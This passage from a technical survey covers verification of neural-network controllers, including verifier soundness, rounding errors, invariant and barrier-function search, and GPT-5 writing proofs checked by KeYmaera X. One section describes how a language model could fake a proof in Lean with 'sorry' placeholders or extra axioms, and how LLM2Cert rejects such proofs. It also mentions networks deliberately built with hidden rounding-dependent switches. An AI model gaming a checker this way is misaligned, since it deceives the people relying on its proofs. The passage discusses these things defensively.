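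N³V took 4.1 hours on the airship. Teuber and colleagues limited each exact recheck to four seconds, and N³V confirmed that 72 regions contain definite counterexamples. With this limit, the list still includes every unsafe region, but it may contain false alarms that Z3 could not reject in time.

### How large a network can be

The aircraft networks were the largest in the study, with 270 neurons each. Teuber and colleagues report that other work on properties of a network's whole input space had handled networks of up to about 100 neurons, and earlier proofs of unbounded safety in similar settings up to about 30.

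Networks in more recent studies are of similar size. Daggitt and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check a drug-dosing controller with 192 hidden neurons and five inputs: the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification covers whole ranges of these inputs, including all ages from 18 to 89, but it is linear. The crosswind car's network has over 20,000 nodes but only two inputs, and its specification is a single linear inequality, so the number of neurons alone does not determine how difficult a network is to check.

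*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers. The table compares some of the competition's networks with the three controllers above, whose parameter counts are calculated from their layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing | about 9,000 | 5 | whole ranges of patient data |
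| Aircraft advisories | about 11,000 | 4, one fixed at zero | all of *J* within the ranges above |
| Cruise control, four layers | about 13,000 | 2 | all of *J* up to a gap of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | slight changes to one image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one or more pixels of one image |

The image benchmarks test *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. The images within that limit make up less than one part in 10^6,000 of all possible images. A tool's success on such a small region is therefore weak evidence that it can verify a controller over its entire operating range, even one with ten thousand times fewer parameters.

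Support for nonlinear specifications is spreading. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express them, so some participants built the nonlinear condition into the network itself. For example, a power grid benchmark adds layers that calculate how far a predicted solution violates the laws of electricity, so the verifier only has to check a simple limit on the output. The new version of the format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations directly, and the 2026 competition included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. But Daggitt and colleagues note that existing solvers designed for nonlinear specifications do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle requires.

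### Trusting the verdict

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier's report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, and a programming error could have caused the verifier to miss one.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a wrong report of safety only if another tool reports a violation and produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, uses sampling and optimisation to conclude that a property holds, and its developer describes these results as unsound. A team at Stony Brook University created the runner-up verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and Ladner and colleagues describe it as "vibe-coded". Its high score is evidence that it makes few mistakes on these benchmarks,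 but does not prove that the program is correct.

General-purpose solvers also have errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects in five solvers, four of which, including Z3, gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. N³V relies on Z3 for both the tiling and the final recheck. A false "unsatisfiable" during the tiling could remove part of the input space from the search, and one during the recheck could lead N³V to dismiss a real counterexample as a false alarm. The safety result for "do not climb" depends directly on Z3's answers in the recheck.

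The next step is to transfer the verdict into the system proof. Teuber and colleagues used a mathematical argument on paper to combine the results of N³V and the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Vehicle automates the transfer, but the theorem provers do not check the verdict. In Rocq and Imandra, Vehicle writes the verdict as an *axiom*, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. In Isabelle, it writes the verdict as an explicit assumption, which all later theorems include.

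If the verifier wrongly reported that the network meets the specification, no contradiction would appear in these provers. Vehicle declares the controller as an unknown function, and some function satisfies the specification, so the axiom that the controller meets it is consistent with the rest of the proof. The theorem would still hold for every controller that meets the specification, but the network in the car would not meet it.

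### Proofs that a small program can check

Some verifiers now produce, along with their verdict, a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual structure of such a proof, a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point divides the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and each leaf contains a list of numbers showing that its case is impossible.

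For example, suppose a single neuron's weighted total *z* is at most 1, and the question is whether its output *y* can be 2 or more. If the neuron is active, then *y* = *z*, and adding the constraints *z* ≤ 1, *y* ≥ 2 and *y* = *z* gives 2 ≤ 1. If it is inactive, then *y* = 0, which contradicts *y* ≥ 2. The numbers at a leaf are how many times to add each constraint to reach such a contradiction. The checker only has to do the addition and confirm that the tree covers every case.

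The difficulty is the size of the tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which uses a proof-producing version of Marabou, notes that the number of case splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Imandra already has a verified checker that can import proofs from verifiers such as Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect the checker to Vehicle, which would replace the unchecked axiom with a proved statement.

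Proof checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found defects in three of them, including the widely used drat-trim. In response, he had AI agents write new checkers and machine-checked proofs that the checkers are correct, with people reviewing only the specifications. Most certificate formats have two such checkers, and a modified Z3 supplies certificates for its "unsatisfiable" answers. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 software packages. This work covers general solvers rather than network verifiers. A certificate for a complete run of Mosaic would also have to justify the linear bounds, the tiling and the polynomial reasoning in the recheck.

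### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a correct proof describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, with rounding downward, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

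Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. They also built networks with hidden switches that change the network's behaviour depending on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the result would still not describe the deployed network.

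These networks were built as attacks, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such switches. But the results show that rounding can change a network's output substantially, so the error has to be bounded for the particular network and hardware. The specification can then include a margin for that error. If the crosswind network's output on the car's computer is always within 0.01 of the exact value, verifying the exact network with a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 is enough.

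The aircraft networks choose an advisory by comparing outputs, so a margin of this kind does not work directly for them. When two outputs are almost equal, a tiny error can turn "climb" into "descend". A suitable specification would require an advisory to be safe whenever rounding could make its output the largest. The envelope must also tolerate small errors in the action, as in the modified cruise-control proof.

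The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance in the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that produced the counterexample still receives its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported the property as true. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

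Researchers have begun to study how to verify the rounded calculation itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), for example, addresses robustness. Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error can be bounded in advance, as Szász and colleagues point out.

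## Searching for an invariant by computation

In every proof so far, people supplied the invariant. They worked out the sum *p* + *v* + *w* for the crosswind car and took the stopping distance for cruise control from earlier work. A computer can also search for an invariant. Under the loop rule, any *J* that meets all three obligations proves safety, even if it was a guess.

### Closing a reachable set on itself

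Bounded reachability computes an enclosing set *X*₁ for the first cycle, *X*₂ for the second, and so on up to a chosen horizon. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) changed the stopping rule. Its procedure continues until some set *X*ₖ lies inside the union of the earlier sets. That union is an invariant because a state in *X*ᵢ moves into *X*ᵢ₊₁, and a state in the last of the earlier sets moves into *X*ₖ, which the union contains. The union includes the starting states, so if it contains no unsafe state, all three obligations hold.

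Rounding up can help here, because a slightly enlarged set is more likely to contain its successor. Too much of it brings in unsafe states, so the shape of the enclosure matters. Bacci and colleagues used *template polyhedra*, flat-sided shapes whose faces may point only in directions chosen beforehand. They tried three templates on a car that follows another car travelling at a constant 28 m/s:

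| Template | Result |
|---|---|
| Boxes | the enclosure grows until it includes a collision |
| Octagons | no collision, but the sets move down the road forever and never close |
| Custom directions | the sets close without including a collision |

The custom template tracks the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, and ignores their positions on the road. People chose those directions, and the computer then found the numerical limits. This saves real work, but the choice of relative distance and speed is much of what an engineer would put into a hand-written invariant.

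The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and each proof had 300 seconds to finish.

| System | Networks proved safe |
|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 |
| Cart-pole, decisions every 0.001 s | 4 of 6 |
| Cart-pole, decisions every 0.02 s | 3 of 6 |

In the cart-pole problem, a cart must move left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. With exact sensors, the successful cruise-control proofs needed an average of 467 cycles before the sets closed, and the invariant was a union of about 610 polyhedra. The other networks may still be safe, because the procedure may never terminate, and a computed set may touch an unsafe state only because the enclosure includes states the system can't reach. All three plants are modeled in discrete time steps, so the proofs don't cover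 the moments between decisions.

### Looking back more than one cycle

A safety property often fails the preservation test because of states that the system never reaches. The crosswind car could be near the edge of the road and moving outward fast, for instance. *k-induction* excludes many such states by assuming a longer history. It has two obligations:

- The property holds in the first *k* states of every run.
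- Whenever the property holds in *k* consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

With *k* = 1, this is the loop rule with the safety property itself as *J*.

Platzer's arithmetic loop, *x* := *x* + *y*; *y* := *x* − 2*y*, shows the benefit. The property *x* ≥ 0 is not an invariant, so the earlier proof needed *x* ≥ *y* ≥ 0 instead. But two passes turn *x* into 2*x*, so if *x* is not negative now, it will not be negative two passes later. The property *x* ≥ 0 therefore passes the test with *k* = 2, and nobody has to think of the stronger condition.

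The same is true of the crosswind car. Take the property that the car is within 3 of the centre line and the sensor reading is within 0.25 of the car's position. A single state with this property can have any velocity, but two consecutive states constrain it, because their positions *p* and *p′* show that the car has just moved by *p′* − *p*. The network has also made its latest correction from two readings in the permitted range. The calculation used for the original proof then shows that the next position is within 3 of the centre. So *k* = 2 is enough, and the proof does not need the sum *p* + *v* + *w*, which someone had to discover for ordinary induction.

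This method cannot prove *d* ≥ 0 for the braking car without a condition on speed, however large *k* is. Suppose the car is 3,000 metres from the barrier at 200 m/s. It needs 4,000 metres to stop, so it will crash, but under full braking it takes 20 seconds to reach the barrier. It therefore satisfies *d* ≥ 0 for 20 one-second passes and then violates it. For any larger *k*, a faster and more distant car satisfies *d* ≥ 0 for *k* passes before violating it.

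*k*-induction also requires small networks, because its queries repeat the network over several steps. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which writes both obligations as queries for a network verifier, unrolls the network *k* times for the first and *k* + 1 times for the second. To keep the queries manageable, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) simplified a spacecraft-docking controller in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. They cut its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, removed some of its inputs and reduced the largest starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They could then use *k*-induction to prove that the spacecraft eventually reaches the docking region. Several reachability methods failed on the same problem.

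### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* assigns a number to every state, and its sign separates an invariant region from the unsafe states. Call the function *h* and let *J* be the condition *h*(*x*) ≤ 0. The three loop obligations then become conditions on *h*:

| Loop obligation | Barrier condition |
|---|---|
| Initialization | *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every starting state |
| Preservation | if *h*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *h* is still at most 0 one cycle later, whatever the disturbance |
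| Safety | *h*(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state |

For the braking car, *h* = *v*² − 2*Bd* works. It is the stopping-distance invariant with everything moved to one side. This form helps because numerical optimisation can search for a function with these signs, whereas an instruction to find a condition is vague for a computer.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use three thresholds in place of zero, which leaves a gap between the values in *J* and those in unsafe states. They also restate the standard theorem that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier function. The "only if" half gives little help in finding one. For any safe system, the function *h* that is 0 in every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else meets all the conditions, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable states, which is the original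 problem.

Many methods use a stricter preservation condition, under which *h* may not rise in any cycle. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition by combining barriers with *k*-induction. The function *h* may rise by up to *ε* in a single cycle, but *k* cycles after any state with *h* ≤ 0, it must be no higher than it was in that state. In unsafe states it must exceed (*k* − 1)*ε*. If a run starts with *h* ≤ 0, *h* can therefore rise for at most *k* − 1 cycles before it returns to zero or below, so it never exceeds (*k* − 1)*ε* and the run never reaches an unsafe state. Setting *k* = 1 gives the strict condition.

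If the plant moves continuously between decisions, preservation becomes a condition on how fast *h* changes at the border of *J*. When *h* is a ReLU network, its output has creases where no single rate of change exists. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that the usual derivative-based methods do not apply at these creases, and describes a replacement that uses the *Bouligand tangent cone*, roughly the set of directions in which a state can move without immediately leaving *J*.

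The physics also makes learned barriers hard to verify. Teuber and colleagues observed in 2024 that nobody had scaled this verification in continuous time beyond simple linear controllers. It requires a network verifier that accepts nonlinear conditions, and few did.

### Training a barrier and looking for mistakes

Researchers now usually find *h* with a neural network that is separate from the controller. The network takes the state as input and returns one number, and it never has to be installed in the machine.

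Wooding and colleagues train with a loss function that sums penalties over sampled states. It penalizes starting states where *h* is too high, unsafe states where *h* is too low, and states from which *h* rises too much. If the total reaches zero, *h* meets the conditions at every sample. It may still fail between samples, so an SMT solver searches the whole range of states for a violation. If the solver finds one, the state where it occurs is added to the samples and training resumes. If the solver proves there is none, *h* is a valid barrier. Researchers call this loop *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS.

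The proof depends only on the solver's final answer. An accepted barrier is still valid if the training was careless or if a language model proposed the function, as in *LLM2Cert* (2026). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats the whole field this way. It groups barrier functions, loop invariants and the ranking functions that prove a program halts into one family. In each case, a proof rule lists conditions, and any function that meets them is called a *certificate*.

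A counterexample in this loop shows that the current *h* is wrong but, unlike one from VerSAILLE, doesn't show that the controller has chosen a bad action. The next *h* may succeed with the same controller. If the loop never succeeds, the controller may be unsafe, the barrier network may be too small, or training may have gone badly, and the output doesn't show which. Wooding and colleagues let the loop run until it succeeds or someone stops it.

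Solver calls are slow, so it helps to find mistakes with faster methods first. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses several heuristic searches to look for violations during training, and also adds the counterexamples that the SMT solver finds during verification.

The check becomes easy enough to handle thousands of variables when the system is *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic is a common example, since more cars now do not lead to fewer cars later. Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system always has a monotone barrier if raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe.

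The states can be divided into boxes, each with a top corner where every variable is at its highest. No state in a box can lead to a higher value of *h* than the top corner does, so a single simulator run from that corner covers the whole box, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

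Feedback control tends to break monotonicity. The crosswind car is not monotone, because moving it to the right makes the controller steer more to the left. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their main results are for systems that are already monotone. Those results are therefore stronger evidence about how structure can help a search than about trained controllers.

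### Changing the controller to suit the proof

Much of this research trains the controller and its certificate together. When no barrier fits, the optimiser can change the controller as well as the barrier, and it tends to produce a controller that is easy to certify.

The certificate is often a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere, and that decreases along every path. Since it never rises, the states where it is below any fixed level form an invariant. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network whose structure guarantees that the function is positive away from the resting point, so the verifier only has to check that it decreases.

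Abate distinguishes two kinds of certificate. Some show only that a suitable action exists in every state, and the machine must find that action by solving an optimisation problem as it runs. Others are trained together with a specific controller and apply only to that controller. This matches the distinction between Angel's strategy and a particular network.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) starts from a policy that engineers already like and adjusts it together with the certificate, with a penalty for departing from the original. The adjusted network may drive almost identically to the original, but the proof covers only the adjusted network.

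None of this helps a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer. The regulator cannot retrain the controller and has to find an invariant for the function it computes.

### Reshaping the state space around a fixed controller

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for a *forward-invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. A loop invariant describes such a set.

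One method starts with the network verifier α,β-CROWN, which can prove that a function maps every input in a given box to an output within chosen linear bounds. If the function is one full decision cycle of the controller and plant together, and the bounds are the box itself, a successful proof shows that the box is invariant.

Ordinary boxes are almost never invariant. For example, a pendulum can be at the largest angle the box allows and still be swinging outward. Unless the controller can reverse the swing within one cycle, the next angle will be outside the box.

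A change of coordinates can solve this, as the crosswind car showed. Its invariant limits each of *p*, *s* − *p* and *p* + *v* + *w* to a fixed range, so it is a box in the coordinates *p*, *s* − *p*, *p* + *v* + *w* and *w*, but not in position, velocity, wind and sensor reading. A person found those coordinates, whereas Song and colleagues train a network to find suitable ones.

They use an *invertible network*, which turns each state into a new list of equally many numbers and can also turn the list back into the state. Their procedure has three steps:

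1. Fix a cube in the new coordinates, with every number between −1 and 1.
2. Train the invertible network, leaving the controller alone, until the cube looks invariant.
3. Ask α,β-CROWN to prove that one cycle maps the cube into itself. The cycle now consists of converting the coordinates back to a state, running the controller and the plant, and converting the result forward again.

In the second step, training samples points inside the cube and on its surface, follows each for three cycles, and penalises any that leave a cube 0.5 percent smaller than the original. It also searches for points that stray as far as possible and repeatedly reuses surface points that failed earlier. These samples only guide the training. If α,β-CROWN completes the third step, the cube and the corresponding set of ordinary states are both invariant by Song and colleagues' theorem. If the step fails, the procedure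 reports failure, which does not establish whether the cube is invariant.

The method found an invariant for each of the 45 controllers it was tested on, all trained by reinforcement learning, while the comparison method found none. In the table, "size" means area when there are two variables and the higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more.

| System | State variables | Neurons in controller | Successes | Successes of baseline | Preferred size | Median size found |
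|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.8 | 1.307 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.896 | 0.346 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 51.2 | 0.012 |

The 45 successes are impressive, since nobody adjusted the controllers to make them provable. The baseline's zeros are much less meaningful, because it was not designed for this task. The baseline, a method by Yang and colleagues, normally trains the controller and certificate together, but Song and colleagues switched off its ability to change the controller. Song and colleagues know of no other work on exactly this problem, but Bacci and colleagues computed invariants for networks that were already trained in 2021, including some for cart-pole. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) also defines its barrier functions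 for a given controller. A comparison with either would have been more informative.

Domain experts still guided the search by choosing a preferred centre and half-width for each state variable, and training pulled the set toward that centre. In every dimension, the centres of the resulting sets were within about 7 percent of the preferred width from the preferred centre.

The sizes vary much more. The cart-pole sets ranged from 4 to 150 percent of the preferred size, while the aircraft sets were only about 0.02 percent of it. The aircraft sets must be thin and slanted or curved, because three of their six widths are typically at least as large as the preferred ones, yet the sets fill only about 0.3 percent of the smallest box around them. Their small volume alone would not show this, since a six-dimensional box shrunk to a quarter of its width in every direction would be about that small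 too. In a set with this shape, a small change in one variable can take the aircraft out of the set unless other variables change to match, so a guarantee that depends on starting inside it is hard to use.

### What the 45 proofs leave open

An invariant proves safety only if it contains no unsafe states, and Song and colleagues did not check whether their sets contain any. If the safe region has flat sides, α,β-CROWN could be used to attempt this check by converting the whole cube back into ordinary states and trying to prove that they all lie within the region.

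The published widths suggest that this check would often fail. Song and colleagues recommend that, when the safe region is a box, the experts use its centre and half-widths as their preferences. Yet all 45 sets are wider than the preferred box in at least one dimension, so none would have proved safety if that box had been the safe region. For cart-pole, the third variable is the pole's angle in the usual ordering, and the median set spans 0.632 radians, or about 18 degrees to each side. Bacci and colleagues counted anything over 12 degrees as unsafe. Training could also penalise unsafe states, but the trials do not show how often that would work.

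The theorem also covers only the sampling instants, when the controller reads the state. To cover the motion in between, Song and colleagues propose computing a box that bounds how far the state can move before the next reading. The invariant, enlarged by that box, must then avoid the unsafe states. They assume that standard methods can supply the bound, and did not compute it in the trials. They add that engineers can ignore the enlargement in practice if the sampling period is short enough, which is often reasonable but is not part of the proof.

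The argument also treats the plant model's next state as the true state at the next sampling instant. But the standard cart-pole model uses Euler steps, which assume that the rates of change stay constant during each step. A real pole would therefore be in a slightly different position at the next reading, perhaps just outside the set. Proving that the cube maps into a slightly smaller cube would leave room for this error and for gusts and sensor noise, which the model omits. The training already aims for a smaller cube, but the final check requires only that the cube map into the full-sized one.

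Such an invariant consists of the weights of the invertible network and the condition that every output lies between −1 and 1. Song and colleagues describe the resulting sets as "highly irregular" and could only estimate their sizes by random sampling. A computer can instantly check whether a state belongs to the set, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the system never leaves it, but no one can learn from reading the invariant why the pendulum stays up.

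The loop rule does not require *J* to be meaningful, just as the network specification did not require meaningful neurons. But an engineer who sees *v*² ≤ 2*Bd* knows that the argument depends on the brakes, can ask whether they achieve *B*, and can work out what happens when they wear. A set of weights does not make such assumptions visible. If the pendulum's mass changes, engineers have to train and verify again. They also have to do so when the manufacturer updates the controller, because the invariant is specific to one network. A compositional proof would need only a new check of ψ after such an update.

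### The largest set that any controller could hold

Another search finds the states from which some controller can keep the system safe, without fixing the controller in advance. A *controlled invariant set* is a set in which every state has some permitted action that keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set, the *maximal controlled invariant set*, contains exactly the states from which Angel can win the safety game.

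*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates that set from inside and outside. The network here models all or part of the plant, and the algorithm is free to choose the actions, although "neural network control systems" usually refers to a network that makes the decisions.

To build the inner approximation, the algorithm starts with all permitted states as one large box. It looks for a single action that sends everything in the box back into the current set. If it finds none, it cuts the box in half and tries each part, discarding any part that still fails at a chosen minimum width. Discarding boxes shrinks the set, so boxes that passed earlier may now fail, and the algorithm repeats the test until nothing changes. The remaining boxes form a proved controlled invariant set. A similar process builds the outer approximation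 by marking boxes from which every action leads out of bounds or into boxes already marked.

Ye and colleagues show that testing finitely many actions is enough, even though infinitely many are possible. They bound the next state by expressions that are linear in the action. As the action varies, the result of checking whether every possible next state lands inside the boxes can change only when one of these bounds crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the actions into finitely many regions, and the result for one action holds throughout its region.

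Platzer showed that removing a game's losing states round by round may never finish. This algorithm always finishes because it leaves boxes below the minimum width undecided. The undecided states form a band between the two approximations, and the band narrows as the boxes get finer.

Ye and colleagues tried two examples. In one, a car must stay in its lane, and a network with 12 hidden neurons models the car's motion. With steering limited to 5 degrees each way and each side of the state space divided into 1,024 parts, the computation took 3.8 seconds. In the other, an agent moves through turbulent flow modelled by a network with 768 hidden neurons. That computation took 80 seconds at the same resolution and 34 minutes with 4,096 parts per side. Both examples have only two state variables. A full grid with 1,024 parts per side has about a million boxes in two dimensions and a trillion in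 four, although the algorithm divides the space that finely only where necessary.

The output could help certify a trained controller. For each box, the successful regions describe actions that keep the system in the set, and together they form a control envelope with flat sides. Ordinary network verifiers accept such conditions, but not the polynomials that made Mosaic necessary. A person would not have to state an invariant, and the envelope would cover many controllers instead of one.

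But the set is invariant for the network that imitates the car, and the imitation is not exact. The network's mean squared error on test data was about 5 in 10 million, but this average does not bound the error in any particular state. Near the edge of the set, even a small error could mean that the real car leaves it. Ye and colleagues leave the extension to uncertain plants for future work.

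## Language models as finders of invariants

Numerical searches tend to return invariants as network weights or long lists of boxes. Language models can instead write short formulas, as an engineer would. But they also make confident mistakes, which seems to rule them out for safety proofs.

### Why a wrong guess does little harm

The loop rule accepts only a *J* that meets all three obligations, so a wrong guess from a language model wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. The same is true when the model writes the proof, because the prover rejects any faulty step.

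This protection works only if the model cannot change what it has to prove. The interactive theorem prover Lean, for example, lets users fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" or add a statement as an axiom. A model could use either to "prove" anything. The system in *LLM2Cert* (October 2026) therefore fixes the theorem before the model starts the proof and rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms.

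The checker must also be correct, and the SMT solvers that most of these systems rely on sometimes give wrong answers. A model that submits hundreds of attempts has more chances to run into such an error than a person who submits a few. Even a correct proof does not show that the problem was stated correctly.

A guess can also pass every check and be useless. The set containing only a pendulum hanging at rest is invariant, but it doesn't cover a moving pendulum. When the task is to find an invariant set, *LLM2Cert* counts any set that passes as a success, whatever its size.

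### The predator-prey game

A forest department must keep the number of prey, *x*, and the number of predators, *y*, above fixed minimums. From time to time it gets money to release more animals, but it never knows when the next money will come. Kabra and colleagues turned this problem into a hybrid game in which Angel plays the department. In each pass she adds *p* prey and *q* predators, and Demon then decides how long the populations evolve before her next turn:

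(*p* := \*; ?*p* ≥ 0; *q* := \*; ?*q* ≥ 0; *x* := *x* + *p*; *y* := *y* + *q*; {*x*′ = *ax* − *bxy*, *y*′ = *dxy* − *gy*}ᵈ)^×

Primes mark rates of change, and *a*, *b*, *d* and *g* are positive constants. The prey multiply at rate *a* and the predators die at rate *g*. The terms with *xy* describe predators eating prey, which lowers the prey population and raises the predator population.

Without intervention, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0.05, *d* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.4 per year, and the minimums are 300 prey and 15 predators. If the department starts with 350 prey and 16 predators and does nothing, the prey first increase, the predators follow, and the prey then fall to about 271, which is below the minimum. Demon can wait until then to end the game, so Angel loses.

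Angel wins by adding 50 prey and 4 predators, which brings the populations to an equilibrium where they stop changing, however long Demon waits. The equilibrium is at *x* = *g*/*d* and *y* = *a*/*b*, which here means 400 prey and 20 predators. At that point, 400 prey are born each year and predators eat 400, while 8 predators are born and 8 die.

The invariant states when this strategy is available:

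*J*: *x*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *x* ≤ *g*/*d* and *y*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *y* ≤ *a*/*b*

The lower limits directly imply safety. The upper limits are needed because Angel can add animals but not remove them. To preserve *J*, she adds *p* = *g*/*d* − *x* and *q* = *a*/*b* − *y*, and *J* ensures that neither is negative. Then *x*′ = *x*(*a* − *by*) and *y*′ = *y*(*dx* − *g*) are both zero, so the populations stay at the resting point until Demon ends the pass, and Angel adds nothing from the second pass on.

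OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote this argument as a 49-line proof script, and KeYmaera X accepted it. GPT-5 had to supply *J*, the two amounts and a suitable proof rule, because the usual rule for differential invariants does not apply directly to the resting point.

However, GPT-5 did not have to discover most of *J*, because the problem's starting assumptions already included both upper limits and the requirement that the resting point lie above the minimums. Similarly, for the chemical reactor, another problem in the same study, one of GPT-5's proposed invariants repeats the starting condition and adds only a few facts about signs. Kabra and colleagues advised the model to take this approach, starting with the initial assumptions and weakening them where necessary.

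### Five proofs with GPT-5

The study covered five problems. GPT-5 began each one by analysing which player controls each choice and how the system behaves in different conditions. In each round that followed, it wrote a proof script, KeYmaera X ran the script, and GPT-5 summarised the remaining goals and the mistakes to avoid. The next round started from that summary.

With this method, GPT-5 proved all five, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When GPT-5 received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two, the reactor and the oscillators.

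Each problem had a budget of $24 for calls to the model, divided between two sets of four parallel runs. A set stopped when one of its runs found a proof or when it had spent $12. Nine of the ten sets succeeded, costing $2 to $7 and taking 17 to 47 minutes. The first set on the predator-prey game failed. The last column of the table covers a harder task, in which the system also had to work out the strategy.

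| Problem | Requirement | Cost of proof, both sets | Cost of finding a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | keep both populations above their minimums | $15.60 | $2.80 |
| Train | stop before the end of the permitted track | $12.20 | $5.50 |
| Chemical reactor | stay below a maximum temperature | $5.70 | $0.70 |
| Reactor coolant | absorb enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant | $12.70 | $10.00 |
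| Two oscillators | keep the sum of their positions below a limit | $8.80 | $0.70 |

A human expert had taken three days to prove the coolant system for a nuclear power plant by hand. GPT-5's two sets took 47 and 40 minutes. Kabra and colleagues describe the three-day figure as anecdotal, but the rough comparison still suggests a large saving in expert time.

Five problems are a small sample, and the researchers designed them to be difficult for existing tools. A problem that is difficult for those tools can still be easy for a person. In the oscillator problem, Angel chooses the starting positions and velocities of two coupled oscillators. If she gives the second oscillator the opposite position and velocity of the first, their positions always sum to zero. She can also set all four values to zero so that neither oscillator moves.

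### Finding the strategy as well

For the harder task, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting assumptions. The system had to find a strategy for Angel and the conditions under which that strategy works. It worked backward from the end of the game. At simple steps, such as assignments, it calculated what must be true beforehand. At loops, differential equations and free choices, GPT-5 guessed a condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checked it. When a check failed, GPT-5 chose whether to attempt a longer proof or return to an earlier guess.

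The system solved four of the five problems, with four runs and $10 for each. Without the longer proofs and the choice of where to return, it solved two. An earlier synthesis tool solved none.

Kabra and colleagues do not name the problem that failed or explain why, but only the coolant system used its whole budget, which suggests it was the one. It also has the most complicated starting condition, which depends on the heat still to be absorbed, the coolant and time left, and whether the temperature will rise or fall. People had supplied that formula in the proof task. The failure would fit the view that finding the condition was harder than proving it, though a single case is weak evidence.

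People also gave a hint for each problem. For the predator-prey game, the hint began "Set the system to its equilibrium point as soon as possible", which is the main idea of the solution. In another trial, the researchers left out the initial analysis and planning. The system then found verified solutions to three problems, but one did not use the strategy they had asked for. The checks could not detect this because the solution was correct.

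In one recorded attempt, GPT-5 confused the players in the predator-prey game. It concluded that Demon releases the animals and Angel decides how long the populations evolve. It therefore planned for Angel to end every period immediately, so that the populations could never fall, and proposed *x* ≥ *x*ₘᵢₙ and *y* ≥ *y*ₘᵢₙ as the invariant. Demon actually controls the time, so he can wait while the prey fall from 350 to 271. The invariant failed the check, and the record ends with GPT-5 having to choose between a longer proof attempt and an earlier guess.

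### Barrier functions

Language models can also propose barrier functions. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model had to design a controller along with the barrier.

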